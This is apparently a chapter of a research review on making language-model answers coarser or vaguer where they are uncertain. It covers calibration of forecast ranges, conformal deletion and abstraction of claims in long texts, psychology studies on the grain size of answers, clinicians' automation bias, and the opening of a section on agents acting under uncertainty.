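Larger models do better, but their 90% ranges still contain the true number less than 90% of the time. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from before the events. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true number 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. The lowest rate was 61.5%, for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so later models may come closer to 90%.

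All the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the question was, but the ranges were still too narrow. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time, but for answers above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 32% of the answers even though its ranges were fairly wide. More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 65% at its lowest reasoning setting to 73% at its highest, while GPT-5.1 did best at its middle setting.

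These are forecasts, which are harder to get right than facts a model has read many times, so the percentages may not apply to questions about birth dates. But they show that leading models of early 2026 gave answers that were too precise even when they could set the level of precision themselves.

### When the samples agree on a mistake

DRAG, CLC and Ellinger and Groh's training all use agreement among samples as a sign of truth, but a model that has learned something false can repeat it in every sample. Gemma gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 samples, but he was born on 29 April 1893. Training changed its answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which is coarser but still wrong. Gemma also gave Nairobi as Jomo Kenyatta's place of death in all 20 samples, though he died in Mombasa.

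The answers "the 1890s" and "Kenya", each one step less specific, would both have been true. None of the three methods would take that step, because nothing in the samples would prompt it. CLC's sets stop growing once they cover all the samples, so CLC would not widen the answer if all 100 samples were 1898.

How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) measured how well agreement among samples separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that samples agree more on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the highest score among six ways of measuring agreement.

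| Questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Facts about well-known and obscure subjects (PopQA) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Questions designed to mislead (HaluEval) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Agreement is useful evidence for ordinary facts, but far from proof. On trivia, it worked much better for the small Llama model than for the two stronger ones. According to Chauhan, this is because the mistakes a stronger model still makes on such questions are more often fixed beliefs. The PopQA results show the opposite pattern, so agreement is not always weaker evidence in stronger models.

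Chauhan calls an error "entrenched" if the model repeats it across samples and also assigns a high probability to its words. Neither sampling nor word probabilities can then detect it. On unanswerable questions, 93% of Llama's responses were confident inventions, and 62% of all its responses had the entrenched pattern. Chauhan reports about 72% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini, but on these questions the measure of agreement gave every response from those two models the same score, so their figures reflect only the word probabilities. A coarser answer doesn't help with a question that has no answer, and Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions before measuring confidence.

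Some repeated answers only look cautious. When asked for the occupation of an obscure person, the models sometimes confidently repeated a common one, such as "politician". "Politician" is a broad term, but here it comes from the form of the question, not from any knowledge of the person.

Labelled questions can show how often answers are right at each level of detail when the samples agree. Suppose that when all 20 samples give the same full date, the date is right 60% of the time and its year 90% of the time. A system that aims for 85% accuracy should give only the year, even when the samples agree on the day. Gemma's results suggest that it needed a rule like this. Cutting its dates back to the year raised their accuracy from 50% to 83%, so about a third of its answers were right about the year but too specific. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. When Ellinger and Groh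 required all 20 samples to agree, 86% of the date questions in Gemma's development set still yielded a training answer. These answers scored an average of 36, against 47 for Qwen's and 49 for Ministral's, although the smaller models' answers covered fewer questions.

Such a rule improves the average but cannot identify the year of Urey's birth as a mistake. That takes evidence from outside the model, such as a document or a second model with different training. When GPT-4o judged Llama's trivia answers, it scored 0.84 at separating right from wrong, slightly better than agreement. For GPT-4o's own trivia answers, the best judge scored only 0.65, the same as agreement, and on the unanswerable questions the judges were close to chance. Chauhan attributes this partly to shared training data, which can lead the judge to make the same mistake as the model it is checking.

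## How can a long text be made vaguer only where it is doubtful?

A page-long biography can contain fifty facts. If a language model is right about forty and wrong about ten, refusing to write the biography discards the forty correct facts. Methods for long texts therefore separately judge each atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", an example from Goren and colleagues, contains three atomic claims, which give her nationality, profession and date of birth. A program can delete a doubtful claim or replace it with a vaguer one.

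### Deleting doubtful claims

A text with one claim removed is a coarser answer, because the full text implies it and more possibilities would make it true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used this to extend conformal prediction to whole texts:

1. Have a language model answer a question and split its answer into claims.
2. Score each claim. One good score comes from five further answers to the same question: the more of them support the claim, the higher it scores.
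3. Delete every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. Have the model merge the remaining claims into prose.

To set the threshold, people check the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions. For each question, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has claims that score 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and those scoring 4 and 1 are false. The threshold has to be above 4, which also removes the true claim that scores 2. They then sort the thresholds from all the questions and use the one at the usual conformal rank for new questions. With an allowed error rate of 20%, at least 80% of new texts will contain no false claims, on average over calibration sets.

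Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections: requests for biographies, questions that people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. Without editing, only about 25% of the biographies were free of false claims. Deletion raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For the Google questions and the mathematics problems, deletion raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points. It removed a quarter of the claims from the Google answers and a tenth from the mathematics solutions.

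The guarantee is hard to meet for long texts because a single error counts as a failure. If errors were independent, each claim in a 50-claim text would need to be 99.6% certain for the text to have an 80% chance of containing no error. With four claims, 94.6% would be enough.

Deleting doubtful claims can remove most of the correct ones too. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026), deletion with an 80% target and Mistral 7B, a small open model, removed about 82% of the correct claims because the scores did not separate them well from the false ones. Fewer than four claims per text remained on average.

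### A threshold for each question

Rubashevskii and colleagues were mainly concerned that the 80% is an average over all topics. They generated 300 texts on each of eight topics and calibrated one threshold for all the topics. For Mistral 7B, the share of texts without a false claim was 86% for inventions but only 73% for landmarks. For Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

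One remedy uses a small neural network to predict, from the wording of the question, how strict the threshold needs to be. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then uses separate questions to calibrate a single threshold for the rescaled scores. Because the calibration comes afterwards, a bad prediction cannot break the overall guarantee, but it can leave reliability uneven across topics.

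With this change, every topic came within about 2 points of the target for Mistral and 2.3 for Gemma, although the method was not given each question's topic. Calibrating each topic separately came slightly closer but requires knowing the topic. The adaptive method deleted about as many claims as before overall, but more of them were about landmarks and fewer were about inventions.

### Keeping the steps that later steps need

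Deletion can also leave a text that no longer makes sense. GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar mentioned that he had polio as a child. Mohri and Hashimoto's edited version omits the polio but still describes him pursuing his passion for sports "despite his condition".

This matters more in mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, describe a problem about points on a straight line with two unknown coordinates, *p* and *q*. The model calculates the slope in two ways, sets the results equal and correctly finds that *p* is 8. It then makes an arithmetic mistake and gets −16.5 for *q* instead of −21.5. Plain deletion removed the mistake, but it also removed the second calculation of the slope and kept the step that begins "Setting these equal", so a reader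 can no longer tell what is being set equal.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues require every remaining step to be true and to follow from the problem, accepted facts and the steps before it. They call this coherent factuality:

1. A language model lists the earlier steps that each step relies on.
2. At each possible threshold, the program deletes the low-scoring steps and then any step that relies on a deleted one.
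3. Calibration selects a threshold at which the whole remaining solution is coherent as often as the user requires.

In one version, a step's score also depends on the steps built on it, so the score rises if confident conclusions follow from the step. On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps.

The edited solutions were also more useful as a starting point. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave them back to the model to complete, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the strictest setting, but only to 26% with solutions edited by plain deletion. At the mildest setting the gap was smaller, with error rates of 14% and 19% respectively.

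The method needs a clear order of dependence, which biographies lack. When the researchers tried to draw such graphs for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions. In mathematics, though, replacing a wrong step with a vaguer one seldom helps. For example, a true statement such as "*q* is negative" isn't enough to calculate *p* + *q*. Vaguer replacements suit descriptive texts better, since most of their claims don't depend on one another.

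### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

If a biography gives the wrong day of birth, deletion may lose the year too. Goren and colleagues' method, Selective Abstraction, tries to keep it:

1. The model writes a text and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions, each of which should follow from the one before. For example, "born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
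4. It rates every version on the ladder. The prompt includes the original claim's rating and explains that a vaguer version should not get a lower one.
5. The program selects the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if there is none.
6. The model rebuilds the text from the selected claims.

The selection works like Climbing, which starts at the most likely leaf of a fixed tree and moves up, except that the model writes a new series of increasingly vague versions for each claim. On average, a claim had between four and five vaguer versions.

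Goren and colleagues show what happened to a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI:

| Threshold | Birth | Death | Unsupported claims | Retained information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 August 1899, St. Paul, Minnesota | 11 August 1993, Beverly Hills | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | The 1890s, St. Paul, Minnesota | 11 August 1993, Beverly Hills | 38% | 68% |
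| 98 | The 1890s | "an older adult" | 17% | 18% |

Cukor was born in New York in July 1899 and died in January 1983. The method kept the correct decade of his birth, but a false birthplace and date of death passed the first threshold because the model assigned them high confidence. The stricter threshold removed those errors, along with nearly everything else of interest.

### Results against deletion and other methods

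Goren and colleagues tested five models on FactScore, which requires biographies of 183 people, and on a sample of 76 LongFact questions covering 38 subjects. Risk was the share of claims for which a program searching Wikipedia found no support. This measure is milder than Mohri and Hashimoto's, which counts a whole text as wrong if one claim is false. The table gives 100 times the area under the curve of risk against retained information, so lower is better.

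| Model | FactScore: deletion | Selective Abstraction | Improvement | LongFact: deletion | Selective Abstraction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11.25% |
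| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 9.93% |
| Average | 47.19 | 38.50 | 20.68% | 25.77 | 22.13 | 13.24% |

Selective Abstraction did better than deletion in all ten comparisons. The largest relative gain was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, but this was only about 4 points because that model made few errors. For gpt-oss-120b, the gain was 16 points. The relative gain was larger on biographies for every model, though for Qwen3-4B the difference was only about half a percentage point.

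The closest competing method was simpler and asked the model to rewrite each doubtful claim without a ladder. Selective Abstraction's area was 7% lower on FactScore and 8% lower on LongFact, but the two methods tied for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from allowing vaguer claims at all, and less of it from the ladder.

The other five methods each produce a single text, so Goren and colleagues compared error rates at the same level of retained information:

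| Method | Extra risk on FactScore (points) | Extra risk on LongFact (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an answer as detailed as the model's certainty allows | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Asking the model to revise its whole answer once | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Asking for four revisions in a row | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| DRAG, which states what several samples share | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| Chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own draft | 15.6 | 20.6 |

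Putting the threshold into the prompt did not work. When two models were told to include only what they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% sure of, their answers had much the same risk and detail at every threshold.

### Setting the threshold

Goren and colleagues choose a threshold for a target risk as they did for Climbing, but they calibrate on claims instead of photographs. For each claim, they use the lowest threshold at which the selected version is true. Over 100 random calibration sets for each model and benchmark, the average risk was close to the target.

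The formal guarantee is weaker than it seems. It assumes that claims are exchangeable, but the fifty claims in one biography tend to be right or wrong together, because the model is more accurate about some people than others. The roughly 2,750 calibration claims come from only about 55 biographies, so a margin of error that treats the claims as independent will be too narrow. The guarantee also has to count a deleted claim as correct, like the root of a label hierarchy, so the error rate among the claims a reader sees can be higher than the guaranteed rate.

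To test the thresholds on different data, the researchers set them on LongFact and applied them to FactScore. Stricter targets still gave lower risk, and the results stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones, though they were less favourable than on LongFact. This is encouraging, but both benchmarks cover encyclopedic facts, so the test does not show that a threshold would carry over to medical or legal texts.

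### How much replacement adds to an accurate draft

An area under a curve averages over every threshold, including ones so strict that hardly any text remains. Huang and colleagues instead tested a similar method, compositional selective specificity, at one setting. The method keeps each claim, replaces it with a single coarser version, or omits it. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports the original and coarser versions. Calibration then picks the pair of thresholds that gives the highest utility while keeping unsupported claims below 10%, with an allowance for chance.

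GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions contained 11,705 claims. Utility is a fixed-weight score in which a supported coarser claim earns 0.6 points and an unsupported claim loses one point.

| Method | Claims kept | Share supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.30% | 0.846 |
| Abstaining on whole answers | 7,365 | 98.25% | 0.607 |
| Deletion | 10,823 | 98.77% | 0.902 |
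| Three options, calibrated | 11,085 | 98.65% | 0.913 |
| Three options, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Abstaining on whole answers was by far the worst choice. It lost more than a third of the claims and was still slightly less accurate than deletion.

The advantage over deletion is small, and it rests on few claims. The calibrated method retained 0.9381 of the detail, counting each coarser claim as 0.6. Since each coarser claim lowers the total by 0.4, their number is

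(11,085 − 0.9381 × 11,705) / 0.4 ≈ 261.

That leaves about 10,824 specific claims, almost exactly as many as deletion kept. The whole gain therefore comes from about 260 coarser claims, which are 2% of the total, or one for every nine answers. The table implies that they added about 245 supported claims and 16 or 17 unsupported ones. This is worthwhile even if a coarser claim is worth much less than 0.6. However, few readers would notice the difference.

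Few claims needed replacing here because 92% of the claims in GPT-5.4's drafts were already supported. Deletion removed only 882 claims, and the three-option method still left out about 620 of them. Goren and colleagues' experiments showed larger gains, partly because most of their models made many more errors.

### Can the model rate its own claims?

Selective Abstraction relies on the model's own confidence ratings, so a false claim with a high rating stays in the text. Goren and colleagues compared three sources of confidence for gpt-oss-120b's biographies by the chance that a random correct claim scores higher than a random incorrect one. This chance was 0.74 for the model's stated ratings and 0.69 for the best score based on word probabilities. It was 0.35, worse than guessing, for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether a claim was true or false.

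The advantage over deletion does not depend on using stated confidence ratings. It was almost the same, at 26.8%, when confidence came from word probabilities instead. But both methods made more errors with word probabilities, so better confidence estimates would improve either one.

Training can make a model's confidence in its claims more accurate. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, which teaches a model to list its claims with a confidence for each. After learning this format, the model trains on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence, and learns to prefer the answer whose confidence better matches the facts. In the last stage, the model is rewarded for correct claims, and the training does not adjust the confidence figures.

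The order in which a model is trained for accuracy and for well-calibrated confidence matters. When Liu and Wang rewarded both at once, about 95% of the confidence figures rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. As the model made fewer errors, it could easily score well by giving every claim high confidence.

CURE deletes low-confidence claims and prints the confidence beside the others. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Its confidence figures became better at separating right from wrong claims on FactBench, a set of varied factual questions (from 0.54 to 0.67), but slightly worse on biographies (from 0.69 to 0.68). CURE does not make claims vaguer, but a method that does could use its confidence figures.

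### Errors added by rewriting

A model can introduce a mistake each time it splits, rewrites or merges claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee covers the list of remaining claims and extends to the finished prose only if merging neither adds nor removes anything. They suggest showing readers the list beside the text.

Goren and colleagues checked several of these stages. Of 582 steps on the ladders, 96.2% produced a claim that was less specific than the previous version and followed from it. Another 2.6% changed a different part of the claim, and 1.2% produced a claim that did not follow. For the rebuilding stage, language models compared 500 finished texts with the 24,446 claims selected for them. They rated 95.6% of the claims as fully preserved, 2.0% as partly preserved, 2.1% as missing and 0.2% as distorted. There were 46 distorted claims, or about one for every eleven texts.

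That check looked for selected claims in the finished text, so it could miss a new claim that merging had created. One published example seems to contain such a claim. A draft about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak gives 31 confirmed cases, "including six in Europe", while the edited version gives 31 confirmed cases in Europe. The edited version happens to be correct, since the whole outbreak took place in Europe, but the draft didn't support it.

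Changing one claim can also make another unclear, as with Kumar's "condition". In ten biographies with 619 claims, Goren and colleagues found 114 cases where one claim depended on another for its meaning. Editing left only four of the dependent claims unclear. Editing claims separately evidently works much better in a biography than in a proof.

### Computing time

Writing and rating ladders takes time, which a model could instead spend on reasoning before it answers. Goren and colleagues compared the two on ten biographies:

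| Model | Method | Seconds | Unsupported claims | Retained information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Little reasoning | 109 | 80.9% | 100% |
| | More reasoning | 231 | 79.3% | 100% |
| | Selective Abstraction, threshold 80 | 281 | 64.2% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Little reasoning | 8.5 | 91.8% | 100% |
| | More reasoning | 88.5 | 80.1% | 100% |
| | Selective Abstraction, threshold 20 | 79.8 | 80.0% | 62.7% |
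| | Selective Abstraction, threshold 80 | 79.8 | 63.9% | 35.9% |

More reasoning barely helped the larger model, and editing was a better use of the time. With the smaller model, more reasoning reduced errors as much as mild editing did, without losing any detail. These times apply when the computer handles many claims at once, so total computation grows by more than the waiting time does.

Even after strict editing, nearly two thirds of the claims had no support in Wikipedia. Some may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Still, when a model has so little knowledge of its subject, giving it a source to consult would help more than editing its text.

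### Vagueness that looks like knowledge

The rebuilding prompt specifies fluent, well-structured prose, so the finished text shows no sign of what the program removed. A reader of the strictest Cukor biography cannot tell that the draft was mostly wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy. They recommend publishing both the share of supported claims and the amount of detail retained, so that a developer cannot improve one by reducing the other without readers noticing.

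Strict thresholds can make sentences so vague that they are hardly worth reading. Goren and colleagues also tried their method on personal advice, using a question about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. The draft suggested that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90, this became "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". In factual texts, this loss could be detected with a measure of information, but there is no agreed measure for advice. Milder edits can also make a text less useful. When language models acted as judges, they mostly preferred the edited texts for the four weaker models but the unedited texts for GPT-5.2.

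Published averages do not help someone reading a single text. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when a system has made claims vaguer, and CURE's printed confidence figures serve a similar purpose. A program that edits claim by claim already records every change, so it can mark those places with little extra work. A reader who sees "the 1890s" with such a mark knows the exact date is worth looking up.

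## Do people decide better with coarser answers?

A coarser answer helps only if the person who receives it can use it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people weigh detail against the risk of error. They have mostly studied numerical answers, where a coarser answer is a wider range.

### Accepting some error for more detail

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people in three studies to rank estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the answer was 159. Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained 159.

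This preference is sensible because the midpoints of the two ranges, 145 and 175, are about equally far from the truth, but the narrow range gives a usable number and the wide one rules out very little. A test that only checked whether each range contained the truth would rank the wide range higher. The result may not apply to categories, though, because a near miss is often useless there. Someone about to eat a mushroom gains nothing from the wrong species name, even if the genus is right.

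The 1997 studies were about the people who produce estimates. In one, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, and the typical participant's ranges would have needed to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another 44 people answered at whatever level of detail they would feel comfortable using with a friend, and their ranges were about as wide. Asking for near-certainty therefore had hardly any effect, and Epstein and colleagues later found the same with language models.

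Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to show roughly how wrong they might be, without meaning that the truth is almost certainly inside it. In the study with the imagined friend, the truth was within one and a half widths of the range's midpoint for about 80% of answers. So if someone names a decade, the true year is probably within 15 years of its middle. Listeners can use such an answer if they know this convention, but will often be misled if they take the range as a guarantee.

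### Choosing between a precise answer and a vague one

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, had students answer 40 questions at two levels of detail, such as a 2-year range and a 10-year range for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The students then imagined being an expert witness before a government committee and chose which answer to submit. In the first experiment, with 40 students, the precise answers were right 32% of the time and the coarse ones 75%. The students submitted the precise answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of their submitted answers were right. Always choosing the coarse answer would have made them right more often, so they gave up some accuracy for detail.

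In a second experiment, 32 students also said how confident they were in each answer. Their confidence in the specific answer was enough to predict 81% of their choices. They seem to have used a rule much like Climbing, keeping the specific answer if they were sure enough of it and otherwise moving to the coarser one. But they underestimated how much the coarser answer would help. On average they expected it to raise their chance of being right by 26 percentage points, from 45% to 71%, while the actual gain was 37 points, from 28% to 65%.

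In a third experiment, another 32 students could win money. A correct coarse answer earned 1 shekel, a correct precise answer earned 2 or 5 depending on the question, and any wrong answer lost 1. The higher reward raised the share of precise answers from 19% to 29% and lowered the confidence students required before giving a precise answer from about 74% to 58%. The adjustment was too small. On the questions with the higher reward, always giving the precise answer would have earned nearly twice as much as always giving the coarse one. The students still earned more by choosing case by case than they would have with either fixed policy.

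### A limit to how vague people will be

In those experiments, the researchers set the two levels. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, let 24 students answer with a range of any width, aiming to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Half of the 40 questions were moderately hard and half were very hard. A student who wanted to be, say, 70% sure of every answer could have given wider ranges for the very hard questions.

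The students did not widen their answers enough. On the moderately hard questions, their average confidence was 71% and their accuracy was 63%. On the very hard ones, their confidence was 60% and their accuracy was 37%. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated the confidence that each student normally required before giving an answer, which averaged 69%. Confidence fell below the student's own standard for 45% of the answers to the very hard questions, compared with 27% for the others. The difference came from how much the students knew, since the pattern was similar when another group answered only very hard questions but had already come across half of the answers in short texts.

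People want an answer to be informative enough as well as likely enough. When no answer is both, they tend to give an informative one that they doubt. How informative an answer must be depends on the question and the audience. Israeli judges accepted "1920–1950" as an answer to when Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president, but they considered "1900–1930" ridiculously vague for when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, moved to the country.

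When a further 24 students could also say "don't know", they did so for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others. Answers below their own confidence standard fell to 20% and 15%. These students could always have given a range wide enough to be safe, but they often preferred to give no answer. A system that follows the same convention would at some point stop moving up its hierarchy and answer "don't know", because "animal" is no use to someone who can already see that the photograph shows an animal.

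### Lists of possible answers

The students in these experiments were reporting their own knowledge. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better with uncertain advice from a model. Its randomised trial had 450 participants and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a person or a place. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which is longer when the model is less sure. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and participants knew how often.

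The table gives the improvement in people's accuracy in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect.

| Task | Average labels in a conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three labels | Accuracy of the model's top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91% |

In every task, people decided better with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three or no help. Fixed lists also helped with emotions and names, but for objects the difference from no help could have been due to chance. Neither kind of list consistently saved time.

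Much of this benefit came from sets with a single label, which helped most because people knew they could rely on that label. A fixed list of three never gives that signal. The trial is therefore good evidence for varying the level of detail with the model's confidence, but weaker evidence that a vague answer is useful in itself.

The trial also had no group that saw only the model's top label. That group might have done well, since on emotions and names the top label alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. For emotions, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 59% for people with conformal sets. An earlier study by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller compared sets with a single prediction, but Cresswell and colleagues object that its images were hand-picked, some because the single prediction was wrong.

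Larger sets of labels seem to help less. When Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 new people larger sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%. With three labels every time, it was 55.4%. The drop from 59.1% to 56.9% is small enough to be chance, but it may have happened because the version with larger sets produced fewer sets with only one label. People did about equally well on sets of the same size in both versions. People also did worse on items with large sets when they had no help, so set size partly reflected how hard the items were.

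How much a long list hurts should depend on what the user knows. Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users, an expert who recognises the right label whenever it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If a list of two contains the right label 90% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. If a list of ten contains it 95% of the time, the expert improves to 95% but the guesser drops to 9.5%. The same reasoning applies to a broader class. "Genus *Lotus*" is a good start for a botanist with a field guide, but of little use to someone who cannot tell the species apart.

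Most people are somewhere between these extremes, and a plain set doesn't tell them which of its labels is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this leaves the best way to use the set undefined. One response is to make people choose from the set, which Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023 and tested on simulated experts. A follow-up by Straitouri and Rodriguez found that real people were more accurate with the restriction than without it. The restriction prevents people from choosing a wrong label outside the set, but it also stops them from choosing the right label when the set omits it. It would have made little difference in Cresswell and colleagues' object task, where people chose a label outside the conformal set only about 5% of the time.

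### When the system gives no answer

Comparisons of abstention with other policies usually assume that, when a system abstains, people decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. They had no AI help with the first three cases. In the other six, some clinicians saw a model's predictions for all three diseases, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

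These results cover the diseases the model got wrong and a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the system more realistic.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had all confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

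The increase in missed treatments is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have affected the results. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through.

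If the model cannot tell pneumonia from heart failure, it might avoid this problem by giving the coarser answer that at least one of them is likely. A clinician would then be less likely to overlook both, but might treat both when only one was present. None of these experiments tested such an answer, or compared any single broader label with a refusal. Wildlife Insights and iNaturalist give broader labels every day, but their published figures cover how often the labels appear or are right, not whether they help people make better identifications.

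### Which texts readers prefer

There is even less evidence on longer texts that a program has made vaguer. Goren and colleagues measured how many claims had support and how much information remained, but neither measure shows whether people prefer the edited texts or make better decisions with them.

Human ratings can be biased towards detail. Goren and colleagues note that researchers often instruct annotators to prefer more specific answers, both in conversation and in factual question answering. Such ratings cannot show what readers would choose for themselves, and a model trained on them would learn to add detail. Readers can be much less forgiving once they discover that a detail is false. In February 2023, a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true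 without the words "very first", but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value as the error drew attention.

### Telling people that detail is missing

When a system gives only the decade of someone's birth because it is unsure of the year, it should say so, even though clinicians missed more treatments when they knew that the model was withholding something. People expect a speaker to be as informative as the situation requires, a principle of conversation that Ackerman and Goldsmith take from the philosopher Paul Grice. Without an explanation, "born in the 1890s" therefore suggests that the reader needs no more detail.

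The forum essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* goes further and argues against ever using vagueness to signal doubt. Part of its evidence is that the probability forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, become measurably less accurate when rounded to the nearest 0.1. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 has no measurable effect, but the essay argues that a small loss probably went undetected. It recommends giving the exact estimate and saying separately how resilient it is, meaning how little it would be likely to change with further evidence.

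This is good advice for probabilities, but riskier for facts and diagnoses. A probability of 37% leaves open whether an event will happen, but people given a specific date, such as "14 March", may remember it and forget the warning. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study made their worst decisions when they could see the model's wrong predictions. A reasonable compromise is to give the coarser answer, state which detail is uncertain, and show the specific guess only if the reader asks for it. Where acting on a wrong guess would do little harm, as with the breed of a dog, the system can include the guess without being asked.

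The wording also matters. "The model defers to you" leaves out which possibilities are still open, and "pneumonia has not been ruled out" might have led to fewer missed treatments. Experience with decision-support tools may also help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used them before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the model withheld predictions, compared with 13 points among the other 181. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with the tools may not fully explain the difference.

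## What is a coarser plan for an agent?

An agent acts on its own conclusions instead of giving them to a person. It is usually a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools for sending emails, editing files, making purchases or moving a robot's arm. When it is unsure of a step, it can guess, stop, or commit to less, though committing to less works differently for an action than for a label.

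### Labels and actions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the person means the plastic bowl. It can say with certainty that the person means one of the two, but the plan "microwave one of these two" is no safer than before, because the robot still has to pick one up, and its best guess is right only 60% of the time.

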